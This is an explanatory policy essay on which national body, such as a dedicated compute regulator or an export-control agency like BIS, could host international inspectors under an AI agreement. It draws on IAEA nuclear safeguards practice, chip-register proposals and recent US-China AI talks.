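# National compute regulators as counterparts for international verification of AI agreements

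## AI agreements and the question of who answers to the inspectors

An international agreement to limit or monitor advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way for each state to check whether the others were complying. One common proposal is an international verification body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would count the specialised chips on which AI runs and inspect the buildings that house them. Its inspectors would need a domestic body in each country, known as the national counterpart, to collect records from companies, arrange visits and answer questions. Nuclear inspectors deal with such a body in nearly every country they visit. AI inspectors do not exist yet, and it is not obvious which part of a government should receive them if they ever do.

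### Compute, chips and data centres

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training means passing large amounts of data through a model and adjusting the billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both require multiplying and adding numbers an enormous number of times, and AI chips are processors that do very many of these operations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Analysts use its H100 chip as a standard unit, converting a mixed stock of chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of H100s with the same computing power.

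Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, housed in data centres that supply electricity, cooling and fast connections between the chips. The electricity use alone makes these data centres hard to hide. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives the usual case for starting from compute. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, depends on compute, and the amount used in training had roughly doubled every six months for the decade before the brief. Inspectors can detect compute because it fills buildings, and they can measure it. Governments can also withhold chips, which they cannot do with ideas. Chip production is concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about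 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

Chips are much easier to track than the other ingredients of AI, because each chip is in one place at a time and somebody has an invoice for it. A finished model is a file that a thief can carry out on a drive, and an employee can leave a company knowing how to improve a training method.

Still, a count of chips measures a state's capacity but reveals little about how anyone used it, and even as a measure of capacity it may become less accurate over time. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make two worst-case assumptions: that developers will be able to spread training across many smaller data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms will quickly raise what a given quantity of compute can achieve. If they are right, a register that lists only the giant sites will miss smaller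 sites that matter. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that developers can rent capacity in another country, which weakens any scheme that depends on tracing hardware.

### What states might agree on, and how they could check

AI agreements could take many forms. States might cap the size of training runs, require safety tests before a model's release, or forbid certain research outside a joint international laboratory. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, discusses a "pacing" deal between the United States and China, and argues that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. Under less restrictive agreements, states could share knowledge about AI risks, supply one another with chips, pool resources in a common project or prepare jointly for emergencies.

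Harack and colleagues use "verification" to mean any way the parties to an agreement can judge whether the others are keeping it. They find that some agreements can be verified today. The easiest is a pooled project, since the partners can see what happens to their contributions. They judge that rules about what data centres may compute cannot be verified yet, but could be after about five years of serious work on special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have examined and trust. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would still be difficult to verify then, mostly because no military wants to expose its weapons to that kind of scrutiny.

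The five-year estimate is a forecast, and others are less confident. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert opinion on verification built into chips ranges from optimists who think it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to those who think it is impossible. The Board expects verification to begin with simpler methods, such as self-reporting and tamper-resistant audit records. If the early years depend on reports and visits, the choice of counterpart will matter a great deal, because that body would compile the reports and give inspectors access. If hardware did all the checking, the domestic agency might do little more than provide the premises.

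States can learn some things about each other without permission, through satellite photographs of construction sites and through intelligence work. But a photograph of a building does not show how many chips are inside or what they are computing. To learn that, inspectors need what Harack and colleagues call cooperative verification, in which one state (the "Prover") tries to demonstrate that it is complying and another (the "Verifier") examines the evidence. When an international body does the verifying, the national counterpart handles the Prover's side.

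The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting scheme in which a developer would notify its host government, or a designated international body, before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the compute would check that notification before granting access to the machines. At first, the scheme would cover only large training runs. Some office in the host government would have to receive the notices, keep them and decide how much of them a foreign inspector may see. The Board warns that even basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal strategic secrets, a problem that researchers call the transparency-security trade-off.

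### The idea of an IAEA for AI

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes civilian uses of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires members without nuclear weapons to accept these checks, known as safeguards. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and where, using accounts kept by a national authority, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find. The IAEA inspects, evaluates evidence and reports, but it cannot impose penalties, which have to come from the UN Security Council or individual states (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

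Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" differ in what the agency would do. Wasil found that they generally described an institution that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, and that only some would have it track chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Only the chip-tracking version needs national compute regulators as counterparts. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) outlined a body that would follow the global flow of chips and check whether companies' use of compute matches what they report. They noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate for American leadership in creating such an agency.

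In the more recent *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage reduces the idea to access and credibility. The body would know where the biggest data centres are, and could go inside to check that no chips were missing and that the AI systems met agreed standards. Nearly everyone would also have to trust it to establish facts impartially. Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material because there is one TSMC and one ASML (the Dutch firm whose machines print the most advanced chips) but nine nuclear powers. The comparison is a little loose, since it sets suppliers against weapon states. Having so few suppliers also helps more with monitoring chips that TSMC has yet to make than with the millions already in use, which have to be inspected in person.

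Brundage says that tracking the ten largest data centres may be very feasible, the top hundred much harder, and the top thousand harder still. Good inspections also do not settle a crisis. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet Iran was still bombed.

An AI equivalent of the IAEA could also take years to create. Bernabei and colleagues count seven years from the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, then three years to negotiate the IAEA's statute and one more for it to enter into force. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, whom Lenta.ru consulted in October for *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), thinks an AI equivalent is unlikely because states cannot easily control the technology's spread.

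### International talks as of December 2026

No binding international agreement on AI includes compute verification. The United States and China, the two states whose participation would matter most, have announced a dialogue, a communication channel and a broad understanding about military decisions, but no negotiations on such an agreement.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reports that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed it. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American team consisted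 of technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials.

President Trump and President Xi agreed to restart AI talks in May 2026 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters before the talks that the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). An agreement that limits frontier models needs that definition, but settling it is an early step.

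In September the leaders of the United States and China met in Washington. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a further exchange for November, but neither arrangement requires anyone to declare any chips. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording, which describes an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a line of communication.

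After a meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement is also a poor fit for compute verification, because counting chips doesn't show whether an officer or a program made a decision. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

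At the United Nations, there have been more appeals for AI regulation than negotiations. In September, a candidate for secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026), and the heads of major AI firms came to ask for regulation the following week. Researchers have gone further than diplomats. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries and elsewhere, explores what the two governments could verify together. This preparatory work is useful, but nobody has signed an agreement.

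### Two candidates for the counterpart

If states reached an AI agreement, one candidate to meet the inspectors would be a dedicated compute authority. This civilian regulator would mainly register and oversee large domestic stocks of AI chips, much as a nuclear regulator oversees reactors and fuel.

No country appears to have a national compute regulator. Some governments have used compute in their rules, but mainly to decide which models the rules cover. The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the Commerce Department, which was closer to a register of compute, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The regulator under discussion in Washington in the summer of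 2026 would also focus on models. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes an industry-funded standards body that would test new systems for dangerous capabilities before release. Such a body could become expert on models without learning how many chips the country has.

The other candidate, an export-control agency, already exists. It licenses or blocks the sale of sensitive goods abroad. In the United States this is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. BIS writes and enforces the rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It decides which chips need a licence for which destinations, rules on applications, keeps a list of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without permission, and investigates violations. Its staff therefore know the chips, the companies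 and the usual ways of cheating. However, they see cross-border trade best. An American chip company normally needs no export licence to sell to an American data centre, and those are the chips that a foreign inspector would most want to count.

BIS's work is also part of the contest that an agreement would be meant to contain. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. Brookings lists the relationship between the AI dialogue and these export controls among the issues the two governments have yet to address. If BIS became the counterpart, the officials who restrict China's access to chips might have to open American data centres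 to an inspection team with Chinese members. They would also decide what that team could learn from data the agency treats as security-sensitive.

None of this disqualifies BIS. A new authority would have to find staff, obtain legal powers and win companies' cooperation before it could answer inspectors' questions. Whether an export-control agency can do the job or states need a dedicated compute authority depends on what a national counterpart must be able to count, disclose and show to inspectors.

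## What a national counterpart does in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards are the best working model of a national counterpart, because every state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must set one up. The counterpart's duties come from the IAEA's template for safeguards agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

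Paragraph 7 of the template requires the state to establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of all the nuclear material that the agreement covers. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, partly through its own measurements, and must take "due account of the technical effectiveness" of the system. Under paragraph 31, the IAEA should make full use of the national system and avoid repeating its work unnecessarily. Paragraph 32 lists what the system should contain, including procedures for measuring material, estimating measurement error, taking stock and reporting to the IAEA. The IAEA has explained that these terms were meant to have a national organisation in each state lay the foundations for international safeguards, as far as possible.

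Paragraph 7 requires a system but lets each state decide who runs it. For years specialists used one abbreviation, SSAC, for both the state system of accounting and control and the office in charge of it. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gave the office a separate name, the state or regional authority responsible for safeguards. The system includes everything needed to account reliably for nuclear material, from the scales in a fuel plant to the conditions in an operator's licence. The authority sets up and runs the system.

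A national counterpart is the body or group of bodies that a state has made legally responsible for knowing what nuclear material the country holds, reporting it to the IAEA, admitting inspectors and making companies comply. It takes orders from its own government, and it has duties to the IAEA only because that government accepted them in an agreement.

### One accounting cycle

Nuclear accountants divide plants into "material balance areas", zones in which staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. Each area has its own books, like a customer's account at a bank. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) also compares nuclear with financial accounting, but warns that the differences are vast. One obvious difference is that bank balances are exact to the penny, while a fuel plant has to weigh and sample its uranium, and every measurement carries some error.

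Suppose a plant that makes reactor fuel starts the year with 10,000 kilograms of uranium. It receives 4,000 kilograms, according to the supplier, and ships 3,900 kilograms of finished fuel, so its books should show 10,100. But the plant weighs the delivery at 3,998 kilograms. The accountants deduct this "shipper/receiver difference" of 2 kilograms, which leaves 10,098. Staff then carry out a physical inventory, measuring or estimating everything on hand, and arrive at 10,092. The remaining difference of 6 kilograms is called "material unaccounted for".

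Those 6 kilograms may not have been diverted, because powder sticks to pipes and measurements are imprecise. If the combined measurement error is 10 kilograms either way, a gap of 6 is unremarkable. The IAEA therefore states its technical conclusion for each area as an amount of material unaccounted for, together with the limits of accuracy. Accounting is simpler at a power reactor, because the fuel arrives in assemblies that staff can count and identify one by one.

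The operator sends its figures to the national authority, which checks that they are correct and complete, puts them into the agreed format and forwards them to the IAEA. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018), operators keep more detailed records than they send to the authority, and the authority keeps more detailed records than it sends to the IAEA. Operators must keep the underlying records for at least five years, and the IAEA can see them, normally at the plant.

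The IAEA's template sets a deadline for each kind of report:

| Report | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under safeguards | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect |
| Inventory change report | Receipts, shipments, losses and other changes, batch by batch | 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened or came to light |
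| Material balance report, with a list of the physical inventory | The calculation from opening stock to material unaccounted for, and every batch on hand | 30 days after the physical inventory |
| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or a change in containment that would let someone remove material | Without delay |

These deadlines are fairly relaxed. If a plant ships uranium on 1 March, the state has until 30 April to send the report. Twice a year the IAEA sends the state a statement of what the IAEA's own records show for each area, so either side can notice a mismatch.

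The IAEA then sends inspectors. It must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice at power reactors and most other sites, though it may make some routine inspections unannounced. Inspectors compare the state's reports with the plant's records, take their own measurements and samples, and check that the plant's instruments work. They may also apply seals and use surveillance equipment. On a routine inspection they may go only to the records and to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance. They may not operate the plant's equipment themselves and must ask the operator to do it. The state may send its own people with the inspectors, as long as they do not delay or obstruct the work.

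### When the figures disagree

If a report does not match what inspectors find, the IAEA can ask the state to amplify or clarify it, and the state must answer. The national authority then investigates with the operator, looking for a cause such as a misrecorded shipment or a faulty scale, and sends a correction or an explanation. Inspectors can test the explanation on a routine visit.

If the answers are still inadequate, the IAEA can seek a special inspection, which may involve more visits or access to places outside the agreed points. The IAEA and the state must consult at once, but the extra access requires the state's agreement. A dispute can go to arbitration or to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency. If the matter is urgent, the Board can call on the state to act before the dispute is settled. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify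 that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, but must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

A national authority far more often deals with sloppy bookkeeping. The IAEA's 2018 guide describes a case from the Millstone nuclear power plant in the United States. In June 2000, while reconciling its records, the operator found that two spent fuel rods were missing from their recorded location. Workers had separated the rods from their assemblies years before and put them in a container in the storage pool. After a long investigation, the operator concluded that the rods had very probably gone to a dump for low-level radioactive waste. The American regulator agreed and fined the company for losing track of them.

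The regulator then checked whether other plants had the same problem. It inspected 13 sites and took enforcement action at 12. It extended the inspections to every power reactor and every other site that stored spent fuel in pools, bringing back recently retired inspectors to help with the work. Of 73 inspections, 17 found nothing wrong. At every site with a violation, the operator had failed to take a full annual inventory. The errors involved loose rods, fragments, pellets and instruments, never whole assemblies. A working group rewrote the industry's accounting standard, which dated from 1974 and did not cover repairs in which workers take an assembly apart, although more than 90 percent of reactor sites had damaged or rebuilt fuel.

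The Millstone rods were a domestic matter, and the IAEA took no part in resolving it. Still, the case illustrates how much of the work behind a trustworthy declaration happens before any foreign inspector arrives. Resolving it took a body with the power to enter every site, read the records, fine companies and change the rules. The case also suggests that separate objects are easy to count only while they stay intact.

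### Why the IAEA checks the findings again

A national authority reports on its own country, and its government could order it to falsify its records. If the IAEA simply accepted the authority's findings, safeguards would rest on the state's own word that it was complying. Paragraph 7 therefore requires independent measurements, however good the national system is.

The IAEA can avoid measuring everything again by, for example, checking a random sample of the national inspectors' findings, as its 2016 guidance describes. Suppose the national inspectors have recorded many thousands of items. If one record in ten is false, 22 random checks have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one false record, since 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times is about 0.1. If only one record in a hundred is false, the IAEA needs about 230 checks for the same chance. These figures assume that nobody can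 predict which items the IAEA inspectors will pick and that their instruments will expose a false entry. Under those assumptions, a small foreign team can use careful national records to test a large stock.

Inspectors cannot find what a state left off its declaration by sampling the items on it. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that inspectors must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. They had limited means of checking completeness until 1997, when the Board approved the model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. It allows inspectors to make visits, known as complementary access, to look for undeclared material and activities or to resolve a question about a declaration.

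The Additional Protocol also expanded the counterpart's job. A state that accepts it must report on uranium mines, factories that make certain nuclear equipment, and some research that involves no nuclear material. The authority must therefore get information from universities and companies that hold no nuclear licence and may never have heard of it. For these organisations, the IAEA's 2018 guide recommends new regulations, open meetings and plain explanations in the national language.

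### Four jobs: liaison, record-keeper, host and enforcer

The IAEA's 2016 guidance gives the national authority three functions: regulating nuclear activities, supplying information and facilitating inspections. In practice, these functions involve four jobs that require different powers and skills.

The liaison is the official point of contact. It passes on the IAEA's letters, tells the IAEA within 30 days whether the state accepts a proposed inspector, arranges visas, and gets equipment through customs. An inspection may stall if a customs officer demands duty on exempt instruments. The liaison needs to know very little about uranium, so a foreign ministry can do the job.

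The record-keeper collects operators' accounts, checks them and turns them into the state's declaration. It needs staff who can recognise an implausible figure and a legal right to demand the data. It also has to be independent of the companies whose figures it checks. The IAEA recommends, for instance, that a reactor's operator not also serve as the safeguards authority.

As host, the national counterpart gets inspectors into facilities and makes sure they can do their work. It provides escorts, radiation protection, records and sometimes interpreters. It also protects legitimate secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access, in which it shields sensitive items but must still let inspectors answer their question. For example, it may choose a route through a building that avoids certain rooms, provided inspectors can still establish what the building is for. The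 ordinary safeguards agreement has a similar provision for documents. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the IAEA must be prepared to study the drawings on the state's premises, and the state need not send them to Vienna.

As enforcer, the national authority makes companies comply. The 2018 guide lists measures in order of severity: a written notice, binding orders, closer scrutiny, fines, loss of a licence and prosecution. Much everyday enforcement relies on licences. A regulator can require operators to keep good accounts and give IAEA inspectors access as conditions of holding nuclear material, so an operator who turns inspectors away risks its whole business. To get inspectors into places without a licence, the authority may need a court warrant, sometimes at very short notice.

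People easily confuse these jobs because one official may do several of them. An agency may escort inspectors well but have no say over the accounts, and another may compile good accounts but be unable to punish a company that sends it false figures. An AI agreement that only named a "national contact point" would settle who does the first job but not the other three.

The IAEA recommends giving all safeguards duties to one authority, mainly because staff who know the accounts can use that knowledge in other safeguards work and the state can respond faster when something goes wrong. Many states with nuclear plants follow this advice and place the safeguards unit inside their general nuclear regulator. The IAEA also accepts divided arrangements, in which one agency may keep the material accounts while another prepares declarations under the Additional Protocol. Specialist institutes sometimes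 carry out national inspections on the authority's behalf. The United States divides its treaty work among several agencies.

The safeguards authority can be separate from the nuclear safety regulator. In countries with little nuclear activity, it may be a unit in a ministry of science or the environment. Where most of the nuclear material is shielding in medical equipment, it may be in the health ministry. Australia has a substantial safeguards authority, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, in its foreign affairs portfolio, while a different agency regulates radiation safety.

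An export-control agency could therefore serve as a counterpart. Some safeguards authorities already handle nuclear import and export controls. However, the 2018 guide describes a state that moved its authority from the Ministry of Trade and Energy to the Ministry of Environment because the first ministry was connected with the nuclear industry. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business, so the same concern would arise if BIS had to vouch for the accounts of American AI companies.

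A national counterpart can be small. In a survey of five states in the IAEA's guide, each authority had between two and five operational staff working on safeguards, not counting managers and general administrators. The busiest authority oversaw eight facilities or accounting areas and reported about 7,000 lines of inventory changes a year, with five staff who spent about 60 percent of their time on safeguards. Teams this small can manage because operators do most of the measuring, as the law requires.

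### Euratom and ABACC

In two parts of the world, a regional organisation does much of the counterpart's work. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was founded in 1957 and had its own safeguards before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. The European Commission runs these safeguards. Operators send their accounts directly to the Commission, which has its own inspectors and reports to the IAEA on behalf of the member states.

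The Commission also enforces the safeguards rules. Under the Euratom Treaty, it can warn a company, put it under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990, it put a German fuel company, Advanced Nuclear Fuels, under administration after finding that the company had broken the rules. National governments keep part of the work. The IAEA notes that a regional authority may handle the main safeguards agreement while a state assigns matters under the Additional Protocol to a national body.

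ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, has less power over companies. It cannot fine them or withdraw their licences, which remains a national task. Argentina and Brazil created ABACC by agreement in 1991, after years of worrying about each other's nuclear programmes. Each country's authorities collect operators' accounts and pass them to ABACC, which maintains the common accounting system and reports to the IAEA. ABACC uses Brazilian inspectors to check Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to check Brazilian ones. If one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may suspend or end it.

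Euratom and ABACC both fit the definition of a counterpart if "national" can include a body shared by several states. A counterpart's jobs can also be separated, since Euratom handles both record-keeping and enforcement while ABACC handles only record-keeping. In either case, inspectors need to know which body has the legal power to do each job.

ABACC is the more interesting precedent for rivals such as the United States and China because each country has its own people inside the body that checks the other's accounts, which makes it harder for one government to falsify accounts on its own. The precedent is limited because Argentina and Brazil had both returned to civilian rule and begun to cooperate before they set up the agency, and neither had a nuclear arsenal to protect.

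### Whether a stronger national system means fewer inspections

States might put more effort into a good counterpart if it meant fewer inspections. The IAEA's template allows for this but does not fix the size of the reduction. It first sets ceilings on routine inspection, measured in days of work by one inspector. The ceiling for a reactor is 50 days a year. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5 percent, it is 100 days plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram", a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons grade. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A plant holding 300 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent has 300,000 × 0.04² = 480 effective kilograms, so its ceiling is 100 + 0.4 × 480 = 292 days a year.

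The quality of the national system matters when the IAEA decides how much inspection to carry out below the ceiling, although it does not appear in that formula. Under the template, the IAEA has to consider whether operators are functionally independent of the state's accounting system, how promptly reports arrive, how well they agree with the IAEA's own measurements, and how much material remains unaccounted for. The IAEA can observe all of these, so a state cannot get lighter inspections just by declaring its authority independent. The IAEA also has to weigh factors other than the quality of the national system, such as the form of the material and the design of the state's nuclear industry.

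Later IAEA documents repeat the principle without giving a figure. The IAEA (2021) describes a voluntary service in which its staff and outside experts review a state's accounting system, and reports 24 such reviews in 23 countries since 2004. It tells states that the technical capabilities of their system can affect how much verification the IAEA does there, but doesn't say by how many days. Comparing countries would not easily show the size of the effect either, because inspection plans also depend on the type of agreement, the kind of nuclear industry and the IAEA's past experience with the state, and these may well be favourable too in a country with an excellent authority.

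Euratom is the clearest practical example. In 1992 the IAEA and the European Commission agreed on a "New Partnership Approach", under which their inspectors would share equipment and divide tasks that both had been doing. This saves the IAEA time because another competent inspectorate does part of the work, and the regional body has to pay for that part. A state that hoped to reduce foreign inspections of its data centres in this way would need a national counterpart with its own inspectors.

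## What a compute counterpart would count, report and show

A counterpart for AI chips would have the same four jobs as a nuclear safeguards authority: liaison, record-keeper, host and enforcer. The liaison work would barely change, because inspectors need visas in both cases. The other three would change more, because they depend on what there is to count and where an owner could hide it.

Chips are in some ways easier to count than uranium, because they are separate objects, usually with serial numbers, and don't need weighing. The data centre takes the place of the fuel plant's material balance area, and its books record deliveries, shipments, losses and disposals, as the fuel plant's do.

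### Krawec's mapping of IAEA tools

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looked for an AI equivalent of each, for both compute and model development. She then judged how feasible each equivalent would be, based on how complex it would be to build, whether several states would have to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could be ready within a year.

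Krawec's "hardware inventory report" is the equivalent closest to a counterpart's daily work. It adapts the IAEA's physical inventory listing, which lists all of a site's nuclear material by type, quantity, location and form. An AI developer or data-centre operator would list all the hardware in a data centre: AI chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems. The report would go to a verification authority in confidence, as states' declarations to the IAEA do.

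Krawec rates the feasibility of this report as low. She considers the idea "conceptually sound", but no international body has the power to make companies hand over the lists. She rates the feasibility of a public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI as high, because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies, which already publish some information about their models, gets a middling rating.

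The low rating is fair for an international scheme but applies less to a national one. Krawec describes a company that makes declarations and an international organisation that verifies them, but omits the national authority that stands between them in nuclear safeguards. A government could require its own companies to report their hardware inventories before any treaty existed. It would have to pass a law to do so, and the companies might well object that their foreign rivals were not filing reports.

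Krawec's list is also longer than a chip count requires. Some of the extra items would help an auditor. If an operator reported only 100,000 chips in a building with enough cooling for 200,000, the auditor would have reason to ask why. The benefit of listing every storage unit is less clear, and each extra item means more work and reveals more of the operator's design.

Even a complete inventory would be only one source of evidence. Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to cross-checking, which also draws on outside information such as news and trade data. A compute counterpart should expect outsiders to compare its register with satellite photographs and chipmakers' sales records.

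### Chip records

Several technical proposals set out what a host state would have to provide, and all rely on some record of who has the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a registry where owners list their chips and where each one is located, and update the entry when a chip changes hands. They think a regulator could set this up in less than a year. Inspectors would visit the declared data centres and check that a random sample of the listed chips was there. If chips might move between visits, the sites would also have cameras and guarded perimeters.

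The more advanced alternative is a chip that proves its own location, for instance by timing its replies to servers around the world. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought sufficiently secure versions were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and different co-authors saw no significant progress and still expected to wait two to five years. A counterpart set up soon would have to rely on paperwork and visits.

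Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of which are likely to hold AI chips, and developers may learn to spread one training run across several sites. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. A counterpart could start its record of a new chip when the chip leaves the factory or crosses the border.

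*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies declare their large clusters, meaning those with thousands of high-end chips, and what they use them for. It says a register of individual chips is not strictly necessary but makes verification easier. Inspectors could then follow random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and people with only a few chips might be exempt. Chips already in use are harder to track because their records would have to start after manufacture.

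The most demanding version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a full treaty text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervise those above 10^22. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, in one place or joined by fast connections, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

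The draft sets the threshold at 16 H100s because a developer with that many would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would break the rule by accident. The draft describes its numbers as guesses and acknowledges that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, but its deadlines still show what a counterpart's year might look like.

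| What the state provides | Content | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First register | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections of the chips in every cluster above the cap | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Updated register | The same, brought up to date | At least every 90 days |
| Transfer notice | Any planned move of AI chips, at home or abroad | At least 14 days before the move, which needs approval |
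| Destruction certificate | Proof that scrapped chips can never run again | Before the chips leave the books |
| Access for a challenge inspection | Entry to a suspected site | Within 24 hours of the coalition's call |

The transfer notice is much stricter than its nuclear equivalent. A fuel plant generally reports a domestic shipment afterwards, but under this draft a data centre would need an international body's consent before moving chips even across town. The counterpart would therefore be involved in routine chip trades, and if it were slow, it would delay the whole industry.

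The draft requires each party to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce its restrictions on AI research. Its articles on chips place the duties on "each Party" and leave the choice of agency open.

### Building plans, access and staff

A counterpart would also have to collect information about buildings. Baker and colleagues borrow the IAEA's practice of design information verification, in which inspectors check a facility's plans and visit during construction. In a data centre, inspectors would look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. The counterpart would therefore need the plans early and the right to bring inspectors onto the site before any chips arrived. Baker and colleagues consider this a supplementary check that a determined state could get round, for example by putting the hidden chips in another building.

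Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring once the site is running. At first, inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips, helped by cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose activity nobody could verify, and the counterpart would need the authority to order this.

Access to people may be as valuable as access to machines. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared, and giving them regular in-person meetings with verifiers. An engineer who knew a declaration was false could then report it. This needs no new technology, but the host state would have to forbid retaliation and enforce the ban. The approach also works less well if a violation involves only a few carefully chosen people, and AI may reduce the number of engineers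 a large project needs.

Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work too. A civilian counterpart may have no right to enter those sites or bring in foreign inspectors. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sensitive sites would have more automated monitoring and foreign inspectors would have less physical access, but the host government would still have to negotiate the terms with its military.

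### The search for undeclared chips

Much of the searching would fall to domestic authorities. Scher and colleagues suggest that they start with mandatory reporting and check the reports against the sales records of chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Investigators could interview the technicians who build data centres, visit sites with unexplained electricity use and pose as buyers on the black market. A records office could collect and check the reports, but the rest is police work, so the counterpart would need investigative powers of its own or a close arrangement with an agency that has them.

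The timeline in the draft's appendix has authorities finding clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, with two years allowed for the rest. But the complete register is due within 120 days, so a government acting in good faith would have to file a first declaration that it had reason to believe was incomplete. The international verification body would then need a way to accept late additions without treating each one as a violation.

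International inspectors would test the search by checking samples of the sales data and asking to see suspicious sites. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. But each needs the consensus of a council that would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

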